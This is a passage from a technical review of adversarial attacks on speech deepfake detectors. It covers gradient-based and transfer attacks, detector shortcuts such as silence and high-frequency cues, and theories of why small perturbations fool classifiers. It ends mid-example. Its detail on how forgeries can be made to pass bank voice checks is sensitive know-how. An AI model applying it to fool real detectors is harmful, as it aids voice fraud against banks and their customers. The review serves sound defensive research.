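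The perturbation budget was 0.005 in the maximum norm and 1.0 in the Euclidean norm. At a fixed threshold, the newer detectors are vulnerable. A forger with AASIST's weights can get it to accept about 19 of every 20 forgeries it would otherwise reject. *Watching the wrong thing*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly reports that white-box PGD flipped AASIST's decision on 91.9% of the attacked clips at a perturbation setting of about 40 dB, presumably the ratio of speech to perturbation.

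The Carlini-Wagner attack has both the highest success rate and the lowest EER on all three detectors. On RawGAT-ST, 97.9% of the attacked forgeries pass the operating threshold, yet the EER is only 20.7%. The EER comes from a higher threshold, which rejects 79.3% of the attacked forgeries. At least 77% of them therefore score between the two thresholds. The bank accepts these forgeries, although most real recordings score higher.

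Raising the threshold to that point would stop most of these particular forgeries, but it would also reject about a fifth of genuine callers. An attacker who learned of the change could aim for a higher score. The low EER is therefore little evidence that RawGAT-ST can resist attack.

The success rates also can't rank the detectors by robustness, because Kayhan and Yan chose the number of PGD iterations separately for each one, aiming for similar success rates. Under the maximum norm, they used 100 iterations against RawGAT-ST and 20 against each of the other two. The attack still succeeded least often against RawGAT-ST, which is evidently harder to fool this way. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled RawGAT-ST almost every time, but it didn't cap the size of the perturbation, so that result doesn't show how many forgeries could pass at a maximum-norm budget of 0.005.

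### A wider comparison, with gaps

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) tested many more detectors in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*. Six read raw audio and six read spectrograms. They tested each detector on five collections of recordings, three of which also supplied the training data.

The raw-audio detectors had a mean EER of 30% on clean recordings, 62% under FGSM and 87% under PGD. The clean mean is high largely because the detectors were already weak on some collections, such as the 2024 ASVspoof data, where their clean EER averaged 43%. On ASVspoof 2019, the three means were 10%, 40% and 80%. Across the six detectors, five collections and two attacks, the EER rose in 59 of 60 cases. PGD produced a higher EER than FGSM in 26 of the 30 pairs of detector and collection, and in the other four FGSM had already reached at least 94%.

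Random Gaussian noise alone gave the raw-audio detectors a mean EER of 22% on ASVspoof 2019 and 47% over all five collections. An attacked detector may therefore fail partly because the audio is noisier than its training data, and not only because of the perturbation's direction. Separating the two effects would require testing the detectors with random noise of the same energy as each attack. Uddin and colleagues list five strengths for FGSM, from 0.001 to 0.2, and five for PGD, from 0.003 to 0.06, but do not say which ones produced the reported EERs. They also give PGD a "step size" of 20, which makes no sense for a waveform between −1 and 1 and may be the number of steps.

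The spectrogram results would be the most relevant to convolutional detectors, but they have serious inconsistencies. For the 2024 ASVspoof data, all six detectors have exactly the same results under four different attacks, and the sixth detector's results match the group averages almost digit for digit.

Some pairs of values are also mathematically impossible. Besides the EER, the study reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random bona fide recording scores higher than a random forgery. An EER of e restricts the AUC to

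(1 − e)² ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − e²

One spectrogram detector has a reported EER of 0.24 and AUC of 0.52 under FGSM, which is impossible because an EER of 0.24 requires an AUC of at least 0.58. The EER and AUC are consistent in all the FGSM and PGD results for raw audio, although they are narrowly inconsistent in one of the clean results on ASVspoof 2019. The raw-audio figures are rough evidence of the direction of the effect, but the spectrogram figures are not usable as evidence until someone reproduces them.

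### Comparing the studies

Four selected results show how uneven the evidence is.

| Study | Detector | Clean EER | EER under FGSM | EER under PGD | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LCNN, large | 3.9% | 36.5% | 54.4% | ε = 1 for both, on the log spectrum |
| Kawa and colleagues | LCNN | 2.3% | 81.3% | 95.0% | 0.0005 (maximum norm) and 0.1 (Euclidean), on the waveform |
| Uddin and colleagues | mean of six, ASVspoof 2019 | 10% | 40% | 80% | unclear |
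| Kayhan and Yan | AASIST | 1.2% | not tested | 61.9% | 0.005 (maximum norm), on the waveform |

Detectors with low error rates on clean recordings fail badly when an attacker uses their gradients to perturb the input, whether that input is spectra, cepstral coefficients or raw audio.

Multi-step attacks also consistently do more damage than single-step ones. In the cleanest comparison, Liu and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD with the same norm and the same ε, and PGD produced the higher EER in all nine combinations of detector and budget, by 2 to 45 points. PGD had ten steps and five restarts, so the margin reflects both the extra steps and the restarts. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports a similar gap for visual deepfake detectors, where white-box FGSM succeeded on 71.7% of inputs and PGD on 99.6%. Testing only with FGSM will therefore usually make an ordinarily trained detector look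 safer than it is.

The attack budgets can't be used to compare how fragile the detectors are, because budgets for a log spectrum and a waveform have no common unit. Even where the units match, the experiments differ. Kayhan and Yan's maximum-norm budget is five to ten times that of Kawa and colleagues, yet AASIST has a lower EER under attack than SpecRNet. This doesn't show that AASIST is far more robust, because the SpecRNet attack also perturbed bona fide speech. When the scores of the two classes move in opposite directions, the EER can approach 100% with much smaller changes to each than when only one class moves.

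### Detectors with self-supervised encoders

The small networks in these studies are no longer the most accurate. In *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, Alavi (2026) attacked a newer detector that combines XLS-R, a self-supervised encoder of 300 million parameters, with an AASIST back end. Its EER on clean ASVspoof 2019 recordings was 0.5%, less than half that of AASIST alone.

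The attack, called Malafide, uses the detector's gradients to learn a filter that replaces each audio sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it. This alters the balance of frequencies in the same way throughout the recording. Alavi learned one filter from 4,000 forgeries and applied it unchanged to other forgeries. Filters had either 257 or 1,025 weights, whereas PGD can separately adjust each of the about 64,000 samples in a four-second recording.

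Even this restricted attack raised the EER from 0.5% to 14.0%, averaged over five training runs and both filter lengths. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world recordings, the EER rose from 11.0% to 37.2%. Results varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about four points on ASVspoof 2019. The attack had no explicit limit on the filter's energy or on how different the speech could sound, so these figures don't correspond to a particular ε. They do show that an attacker with the gradients can exploit errors left by the large encoder, using a single pattern across thousands of forgeries.

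*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested three detectors under 24 ordinary signal-processing alterations that used no gradients. The detectors had frozen self-supervised encoders, whose weights stayed fixed after pretraining. Their mean EERs were 12.8%, 13.4% and 14.8%. Noise as loud as the speech was the worst case for two of them, with EERs of 31.2% and 36.0%. For the third, based on an encoder called WavLM, the worst case was a filter that removed frequencies below 2.5 kHz, which raised the EER to 71.0%.

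## Does the attack work without access to the detector?

Banks don't publish their detectors' weights, so a forger usually can't compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. The forger can instead compute a perturbation on another detector, the source, and send the perturbed forgery to the bank's detector, the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it requires no knowledge of the target's weights, gradients or scores.

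The attacker still has to guess the target's training data and how it prepares its input. Liu and colleagues gave source and target the same training data and the same front end. Kawa and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the datasets and the preprocessing. Their preprocessing resampled recordings to 16,000 samples per second, removed silences longer than 0.2 seconds, and trimmed or repeated each recording to fill about four seconds. They consider this assumption realistic because public datasets are few, preprocessing is fairly standard, and an attacker could reasonably assume that a system uses a popular network such as the LCNN. Both studies therefore describe an attacker who guesses well, and a detector that a bank trained on private recordings would be harder to imitate.

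### Why two detectors can share an error

The linear detector from the earlier example had weights (2, −1, 0.5), so its sign step at ε = 0.1 was (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1). Suppose the target is a second linear detector with weights (1.5, −0.8, −0.4). The two detectors agree on the signs of the first two weights and disagree on the third. The same perturbation raises the target's score by

1.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.19

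An attacker who knew the target's weights could have raised its output by 0.27, so the perturbation computed on the other model achieves 70% of the maximum shift. In general, each input value adds to the shift if its perturbation has the same sign as the target's weight and subtracts from it if the signs differ, in proportion to the size of that weight.

On a long input, an attack can transfer even if the source model's gradient signs only weakly match the target's. If the target gives 64,000 audio samples weights of equal size, a source that matches 55% of its signs produces a tenth of the largest possible shift in the target's output. That fools the target if the perturbation budget is at least ten times what a white-box attacker would need. Random signs match about half the time, so they produce almost no shift.

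When detectors are trained on the same recordings to find the same traces of forgery, their gradients should agree more often than by chance. But real networks are nonlinear, so the gradients may agree at one point and diverge a few steps later. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kawa and colleagues measured this agreement, so they had to infer the cause of transfer from error rates.

### Results from small groups of detectors

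Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of their large LCNN, small LCNN and SENet. They describe the attacks as successful in all pairings but published the results only as a plot. PGD usually transferred better than FGSM. Perturbations from the large LCNN damaged the two small networks more than the small networks' perturbations damaged the large one. The large LCNN's perturbations also raised the small LCNN's EER more than the SENet's. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that attacks transfer more easily between similar architectures.

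The small LCNN may instead be easier to fool than the SENet whichever model is used to compute the attack. It was easier to fool at all three budgets when PGD used each model's own gradients. The two LCNNs also share a training loss that the SENet lacks, so they have more in common than architecture.

Kawa and colleagues published EERs for every pairing of their three detectors. The table shows these EERs averaged over the three strengths of each attack. The last column gives the target's mean EER when the attacker uses the target's own gradients.

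| Source | Target | FGSM | Euclidean PGD | FAB | Mean, transfer | Mean, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRNet | LCNN | 25.3% | 23.0% | 11.7% | 20.0% | 78.7% |
| RawNet3 | LCNN | 10.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 78.7% |
| LCNN | SpecRNet | 27.9% | 42.7% | 26.4% | 32.4% | 88.0% |
| RawNet3 | SpecRNet | 15.9% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 88.0% |
| LCNN | RawNet3 | 9.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 48.6% |
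| SpecRNet | RawNet3 | 8.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 48.6% |

Attacks crafted on the LCNN and tested on SpecRNet, or the reverse, are far weaker than white-box attacks, but they still raise the equal error rate (EER) to about 9 times a clean rate of 2.3% and about 13 times a clean rate of 2.6%. Transfer to or from RawNet3 is much weaker than between these two models. The attacks also perturbed bona fide speech, which a fraudster couldn't do.

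### Is network size the reason?

Kawa and colleagues attribute these results to network size. RawNet3 has more than 30 times as many parameters as either of the others. According to them, networks of different sizes rely on different patterns, so an attack on one may not alter the traces that another uses.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this poorly. Their large LCNN has about twenty times as many parameters as either small network, yet it was the strongest source of transferred attacks. A difference in size evidently doesn't prevent transfer when the detectors share a front end.

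RawNet3 also differs from the other two detectors in its input, since it takes the raw waveform while they take LFCC features. Kawa and colleagues rejected the shared front end as an explanation after an experiment with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) gave comparable results. MFCC features resemble LFCC features but use narrower frequency bands at low frequencies. The experiment therefore doesn't separate spectral features from raw audio, because the two detectors still had the same front end if both switched to MFCC, and similar ones if only one did.

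*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attacks transfer between detectors trained on LFCC features, MFCC features, log spectrograms and raw waveforms. The attacks altered spoofed recordings with an iterative form of FGSM. The table shows how many of the forgeries that fooled the source detector also fooled the target detector.

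| Source | LFCC target | MFCC target | Spectrogram target | Waveform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| MFCC | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Spectrogram | 96% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Waveform | 64% | 39% | 99% | 100% |

Attacks transfer almost completely among the spectral detectors. Changing feature details, such as the number of coefficients, lowered the average transfer rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Keeping the choice between LFCC and MFCC secret would therefore have protected these detectors very little.

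Perturbations computed on spectral detectors never fooled the waveform detector. Deng and colleagues used a residual image network for all spectral features and RawNet for waveforms, so the detectors differed in both input and architecture. The result seems to explain RawNet3's isolation, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible.

Another of their tests makes the input explanation less convincing. They trained waveform detectors that took in 64,600, 48,000 or 40,000 samples of audio. Perturbations computed on the detector with the longest input fooled the other two only 1% of the time, even though all three shared their architecture, training data and type of input. The waveform detectors may have learned patterns unusually specific to each one. Alternatively, the perturbations may have moved their scores towards "spoofed", which would not count as a success because the inputs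 were forgeries.

Input length also mattered for some spectral targets. Perturbations from the waveform detector with the longest input fooled the LFCC target 64% of the time when it took in all 64,600 samples, 23% at 48,000 and 7% at 40,000. The spectrogram targets were much less protected, with rates of 99%, 97% and 82% at the same lengths.

The high rates in this study come from favourable conditions. Deng and colleagues say they used ASVspoof 2021, but their recording counts match the training and development sets of ASVspoof 2019, which both contain the same six forgery methods. All the detectors averaged at least 99% accuracy on clean recordings. An attacker facing a detector trained on other forgeries might do much worse.

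### Shared weakness or added noise

A perturbation can also damage a target just by adding noise. In Kawa and colleagues' tests, white-box success did not predict transfer, in a pattern that suggests this happened. FGSM using RawNet3's own gradients was weak, with an EER of 21.1% at the largest budget. The same perturbations gave SpecRNet an EER of 20.6%. If they exploited anything specific to RawNet3, we would expect a wider gap.

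FAB, by contrast, raised RawNet3's own EER to between 74% and 85% but left the LCNN and SpecRNet at their clean error rates. FAB keeps its changes as small as possible, so they may not fool a target model whose decision boundary is slightly further away. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of a challenge-and-response test for deepfake callers, likewise reports that most of the samples that transferred had fooled the source model with high confidence.

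*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests a single FGSM perturbation computed on AASIST and added to every waveform. The perturbation never fooled AASIST but transferred strongly to two networks that use cepstral features. Those networks had the different task of identifying the vocoder, the program that generated the waveform. An attack counted as successful if the network named the wrong vocoder, even if it would still have recognised the speech as synthetic. FGSM also degraded the audio substantially. The transfer is more likely due to general damage to the recordings than to a weakness shared with AASIST.

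Testing the detectors with random noise of the same energy would show how much of the error comes from noise alone, but Liu, Kawa, Deng and their colleagues report no such test. Noise may therefore account for an unknown part of the transfer EERs of 20% and 32% between the LCNN and SpecRNet.

### A controlled comparison on faces

Comparing three detectors can't separate the effects of size, architecture, input and training data. To separate such effects, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 face detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They used each detector to perturb 2,000 manipulated images, changing pixel values by at most 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59.

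They used two attacks. The first was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes an automatic version of PGD and FAB. The second was a Carlini-Wagner attack that optimised each perturbation over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, so that it would still work after such changes. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and target shared a property, holding their other measured properties constant.

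| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. The ranking of the properties depends on the attack, so none is the main cause of transfer in general. The results support Liu and colleagues' view that similar architectures help, and suggest that sharing training data, as the speech studies did, can help the attacker considerably. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, and each combination had only one training run.

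The pretraining result may matter for newer speech detectors, many of which build on a public self-supervised encoder. An attacker can study that encoder even if a bank keeps its detector's final weights secret. However, the pretraining result comes from work on faces, and the little evidence from audio is mixed. *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, which studies singing-voice deepfakes, reports that existing attacks often fail against detectors with self-supervised encoders, but that a stronger attack succeeds much more often.

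### How much secrecy protects a detector

In Kawa and colleagues' experiments, white-box EERs averaged over attack settings were about 3 to 14 times the transfer EERs. Mamede and colleagues found a similar gap in success rates, with white-box attacks succeeding more than 99% of the time and transfer attacks succeeding on average 7.2% of the time for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. White-box figures therefore greatly overstate the risk from an attacker who picks one source model blindly and gets one attempt.

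The gap narrows when the attacker guesses well or can try several sources. It almost vanished between the spectral detectors of Deng and colleagues. Mamede and colleagues tested several sources and counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbed version of it fooled the target. They excluded sources that shared the target's network design or had seen its full set of manipulated training images, and the mean success rate was 64.5%. Each image had 60 or 80 perturbed versions, so a real attacker would need feedback from the target to find one that worked. Secrecy alone doesn't make that search harder, but limiting failed calls would.

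An attacker can also develop an attack against several detectors at once. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a generative network against a group of substitute detectors. This isn't a gradient-sign method, so their results shouldn't be compared directly with the FGSM and PGD figures. *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors* (2025) combined the gradients of several detectors in an iterative sign attack, but still describes transfer to every detector as a challenge.

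Most of these experiments delivered the perturbed file directly to the target. Kamel and colleagues conclude from their survey that adversarial perturbations often fail when played over the air, as they would be if a caller used a loudspeaker. Secret weights and over-the-air playback both lower the risk, but no study has measured how well the two together protect a deployed bank detector.

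## Why do such small changes cross the decision boundary?

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. A change of a thousandth of full scale can alter a detector's label only if the boundary passes that close to the recording, and the white-box results imply that for most recordings it does. Researchers, mostly working on images, have offered four explanations: networks respond almost linearly to inputs with many values, they rely on cues that are easy to disturb, training determines the boundary only near clean data, and the boundary curves. All four can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which attacks should work.

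### Near-linearity in high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers prefer nearly linear components because these are easier to train. But a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when every input changes slightly.

Take a linear detector that reads four seconds of audio, or 64,000 samples. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.001. The sign perturbation moves the score by

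64,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.64

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

√64,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0025

Both perturbations change every sample by the same amount, so they have the same energy, but the first moves the score about 253 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it would be 126 for a one-second recording.

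The perturbation can even affect the score more than the speech does. Speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 would typically contribute about 0.13 to the score if it had no relation to the signs of the weights, while a perturbation 50 times weaker contributes 0.64. Actual clean scores should be larger than 0.13 because training aligns the weights with real differences between the classes, but no natural recording matches the signs of all 64,000 weights.

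High dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews proofs that they must exist when the data spread out so evenly that most points lie near any possible boundary, as with points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional cube. It also reviews a proof that they need not exist if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. Speech fills a tiny part of the space of possible waveforms, so the proofs that adversarial examples must exist may not apply to it.

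Existence proofs also don't explain why attacks find adversarial examples so easily. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step is enough to find one in fully connected networks with random weights. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the Euclidean change needed in such networks is roughly the length of the input divided by the square root of its dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64,000 samples, that would be about 48 dB below the speech. These networks are untrained, so a network can be vulnerable without any misleading cue in its training data. The theory for convolutional networks is less complete, and an earlier proof that they have adversarial examples doesn't show how to find them.

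PGD does more damage to spoofing detectors than FGSM, even at the smallest budget Liu and colleagues tested, where it raised the small LCNN's EER about eight times as much. If the detectors were linear within the attacker's budget, the two attacks would do equal damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly on image networks, which are made of many linear pieces. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

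That conclusion seems too strong. A path can cross many linear pieces with similar slopes, in which case one step along it will still change the score a lot. FGSM at ε = 1 raised the EERs of Liu and colleagues' detectors to between 25% and 37%, so the gradient at the starting point evidently remains useful over some distance. Near-linearity can explain why tiny changes add up, but it leaves much of PGD's extra damage unexplained.

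### High-frequency cues

The linear example gives every sample equal weight, whereas a trained detector may depend heavily on one part of the signal. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, found that RawNet3, the best of the existing voice detectors they compared, depends on high frequencies. They used a high-pass filter, which removes everything below a cutoff. RawNet3's accuracy did not drop markedly until the cutoff reached about 6 kHz for fake recordings and about 4 kHz for real ones.

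They then ran PGD on the spectral magnitudes, restricting the attack to progressively narrower bands. The perturbations were very faint, with an average speech-to-perturbation ratio of 68.7 dB. The table gives the share of recordings that RawNet3 classified correctly after two attack steps.

| Frequencies attacked | Real recordings | Fake recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 75.9% |
| 0–8 kHz | 65.0% | 5.7% |
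| 2–8 kHz | 74.3% | 6.8% |
| 4–8 kHz | 87.2% | 8.5% |
| 6–8 kHz | 95.2% | 12.3% |

An attack confined to the top quarter of the spectrum lowers accuracy on fakes by about 91% as much as an attack on the whole spectrum. The narrower attack barely affects accuracy on real recordings, which fits the filter test, where the evidence for "real" extended to lower frequencies.

The filter test shows that high frequencies are enough for RawNet3 to recognise fakes, and other tests suggest it also needs them. Of 24 ordinary distortions, the most harmful was aliasing, which the researchers produced by reducing the sampling rate and then restoring it. This removes the high frequencies and also adds distortion. Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation too faint to hear can still be large relative to the speech signal there.

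Zhang and colleagues also attacked the waveform at ε = 0.0001, a fifth of the smallest FGSM budget that Kawa and colleagues used. A two-step attack using RawNet3's own gradients cut its accuracy on fakes to 3.5%. Kawa and colleagues had found RawNet3 fairly robust to FGSM and PGD, but they measured EER, which can stay low even when most attacked fakes pass a fixed threshold. The two studies also used different training data.

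Perturbations computed on other models also suggest that RawNet3 relies on a fragile cue. Those from a separately trained copy of RawNet3 cut its accuracy on fakes to 8.1%, and those from a completely different network cut it to 17.3%. The different network's perturbations also raised accuracy on real recordings from 96.1% to 100%, although the attack was meant to make real speech look fake. Almost everything moved towards "real", as one would expect if RawNet3 calls a recording fake because of a faint pattern that many kinds of disturbance can cover up.

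Training with random noise, filters and other distortions largely removed this weakness. The perturbations from the different network then only lowered accuracy on fakes from 94.7% to 91.7%. But when the attacker used the retrained detector's own gradients and took five steps over the whole spectrum, the detector classified only 14.9% of fakes and 7.5% of real recordings correctly. Reliance on an easily masked cue therefore explains much of the original failure, but a detector that no longer relies on that cue can still be vulnerable.

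High frequencies contain real evidence of whether speech is synthetic, so filtering them out is not a general solution. *SONAR* (2025) reports that synthetic speech differs from real speech in the balance between low and high frequencies and in how the two vary together. Zhang and colleagues found low-frequency features more robust but insufficient to train an effective detector, so they designed F-SAT, a form of adversarial training that perturbs only selected frequencies. However, *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that low-pass filtering can reduce the EER on test speech that has already had silence removed.

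The finding also doesn't extend to every detector. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, muted one frequency band at a time in recordings that mixed speech with background sounds. For a detector built on XLS-R, muting 0–0.8 kHz raised the EER on fake speech from 21.2% to 32.5%, while muting 7.2–8 kHz raised it only to 22.4%. For a detector built on the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, muting the top band raised the EER most, from 23.2% to 28.4%. They conclude that the encoder largely determines which frequencies matter. But muting a band removes all its evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a small perturbation could reverse that evidence.

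### Shortcuts in the training data

Some cues have nothing to do with how a machine produces speech. In ASVspoof 2019, bona fide recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end than spoofed ones. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) showed that the length of these silences alone is a strong clue to the correct label. A detector can learn this difference as a shortcut, a cue that works only because of how the dataset was assembled.

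Newer encoders don't prevent the problem. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a self-supervised encoder that they kept frozen. When they trimmed silence from the test recordings but not the training recordings, the EER rose at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 points.

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell shortcuts from real evidence. They distinguish three kinds of cue: traces that the synthesis method always leaves; side effects of a particular production process, such as unusual silences; and conditions that affect both genuine and spoofed speech, such as telephone compression. A side effect becomes a shortcut if it correlates with the label in the training data and the detector's internal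 representation encodes it. To test whether the detector encodes a suspected cue, they alter the cue, leave the speech unchanged, and measure the detector's errors, weighted by severity, at a fixed threshold.

One detector, fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019, had a detection cost of 0.004 on clean recordings. Adding four seconds of silence before spoofed utterances increased the cost by 64 times that value, to about 0.26. However, the detector reads only about four seconds of audio, so leading silence could push most of the speech out of its input if the recording is cut to length afterwards. Adding the silence at the end avoids this problem, and it still raised the cost to about 0.18.

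A second detector, whose training included recordings with silence trimmed, had a much smaller relative increase in cost. Silence at the end of spoofed utterances still raised its cost from 0.20 to about 0.28, which was higher than the first detector's, although Rubio and colleagues describe detectors trained this way as fully decoupled from the shortcut. Trimming seems to have reduced the dependence on silence but made clean performance considerably worse.

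The effects of frequency filters are harder to interpret. Removing 0–2 kHz from both classes made all five detectors in the study perform much worse, but the filter may have removed real traces of synthesis. Rubio and colleagues favor this explanation because the effect was so widespread.

A gradient-sign perturbation can change the faint background sound in a recording's silent parts, although it can't add seconds of silence. Elabid and Arar counted the start or end of a recording as silence if it was more than 40 dB below the loudest part. If the loudest part has a level of 0.1, such silence is below 0.001, so a perturbation with ε = 0.001 would be louder than the silence. A detector that depends on the background sound there could be very easy to disturb. This is an inference, since the silence experiments didn't use gradients.

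### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) turned the idea of fragile cues into a general theory. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label on clean data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. On this view, an adversarial example contains real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people don't notice.

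Suppose a detector can use two cues. The first is +0.5 for bona fide speech and −0.5 for spoofed speech, and is right 80% of the time. The second is +0.0005 or −0.0005, and is right 99% of the time. Training for clean accuracy favours the second cue. An attacker who can change each cue by 0.001 can always reverse the second, so the accuracy of a detector that uses only that cue falls from 99% to zero, while a detector that uses only the first cue stays at 80%.

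Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images until a network assigned them to another class, then labelled them with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images could still classify ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify the new class. In a second experiment, they built a dataset intended to contain only robust features, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

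One objection is that these patterns may be less useful than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Success at the one classification task from which researchers extracted the features is weaker evidence that they are useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also argues that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data at all. It calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

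Transfer attacks can roughly distinguish these cases, because different networks trained on similar data can share features but are less likely to share accidental blind spots. The speech evidence suggests both occur. Perturbations transferred almost completely between Deng and colleagues' spectral detectors, and Zhang and colleagues' perturbations worked nearly as well on a retrained copy of RawNet3. But perturbations computed on one of Deng and colleagues' waveform detectors almost never fooled the others. A stricter test would be to relabel perturbed forgeries as bona fide, train a new detector on them, and see whether it works on clean speech. Liu, Kawa, Zhang and their colleagues did not run this test.

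### What training leaves free

Ordinary training penalises errors only on the recordings in the training set. ASVspoof 2019 has 25,380 of these, while the small LCNN's input has 517,800 values. The recordings can vary in at most 25,380 independent directions, which leaves more than 490,000 along which the training data don't vary.

Each training update to a linear detector adds multiples of training recordings to its weights, so training can't change how the detector responds in directions orthogonal to every recording. The random starting weights remain in those directions unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them, and an attacker can use whatever is left. A convolutional network is more constrained because it applies the same filters everywhere, but its training loss still doesn't specify what the network should output a short distance from each recording.

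One might hope to solve this by pushing the classes further apart. Both LCNNs of Liu and colleagues used a loss that does so inside the network. It multiplies the angle between a recording's feature vector and the vector for its correct class by four before comparing it with the angle to the other class. If the two class vectors point in opposite directions, ordinary training needs an angle θ below 90° for a correct decision. The stricter loss requires

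4θ < 180° − θ, so θ < 36°

Recordings that meet this condition lie within 36° of their class vector, which leaves an empty gap of 108° between the classes.

The gap separates learned features, though, and the attacker changes the input. How far the input must move depends on how steeply the features respond to it. If K is the fastest rate at which any input change can turn the feature vector, then

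distance to the boundary at the input ≥ angle to the boundary ÷ K

Suppose one network has an angle of 54° and a K of 60,000° per unit of input, while another has an angle of 30° and a K of 10,000° per unit. Dividing the angle by K gives a guaranteed distance of 0.0009 for the first network and 0.003 for the second, so the second has a larger guaranteed margin at the input despite its smaller margin between features. The LCNN loss rewards a wide angle but does not limit K.

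Liu and colleagues' results show that a margin between features does not guarantee robustness. The large LCNN had an EER of 0.05% on the development set, so it separated familiar forgeries from genuine speech almost perfectly. Under PGD at ε = 5, both LCNNs still had higher EERs on the evaluation set than the SENet, which had no such margin. However, the new kinds of forgery in the evaluation set may have had smaller margins even before the attack.

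### Measuring the distance to the boundary

For a linear detector, the distance to the boundary is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the 64,000-sample example, that sum is 640, so a forgery that scores 0.3 below the threshold is only 0.3/640, or about 0.0005, from the boundary. A real network has no such formula. An attack on it can give only an upper bound on the distance, and only if the attack succeeds.

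In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) use successful attacks to estimate how much boundary a network has in a given region. They run FGSM with a very small ε on 100,000 random points and use the share whose label changes to estimate the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. If the layer is thin enough, its volume is nearly proportional to the boundary's surface area. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is in principle too low.

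The method is unreliable in networks trained long past their best test performance, where gradients at points far from the data were often so small that the computer recorded them as zero. FGSM then has no direction to follow, so it can fail even when the boundary is close. Gradient masking involves the same ambiguity, since a detector seems robust because its gradients are uninformative. The method is also less reliable at larger ε, where FGSM finds the boundary less consistently and the measured volume grows too slowly.

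Burfitt and colleagues tested small networks that classify digits, clothing and tiny photographs, with ε between 0.0003 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the convolutional networks, the boundary near the training data was smallest at or just before the settings that gave the best test accuracy. The study was about accuracy on new data, so it doesn't establish that a smaller boundary makes a network harder to attack, and the method has not been tested on spoofing detectors.

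### Curvature

A curved boundary can lie close to a recording and still be missed by a single large step. The gradient at the recording gives the best direction there, but each input value can affect what the others should do. Imagine a detector with two input values, a and b, and the score

s = −0.05 + a + 0.2b − 20ab

A forgery at a = 0, b = 0 scores −0.05 and is rejected at a threshold of 0. The score's derivatives with respect to a and b are both positive there, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises each value by 0.1. A linear detector with the same derivatives would then give a score of 0.07 and accept the forgery. The actual score is −0.13, because the last term lowers the score when a and b rise together.

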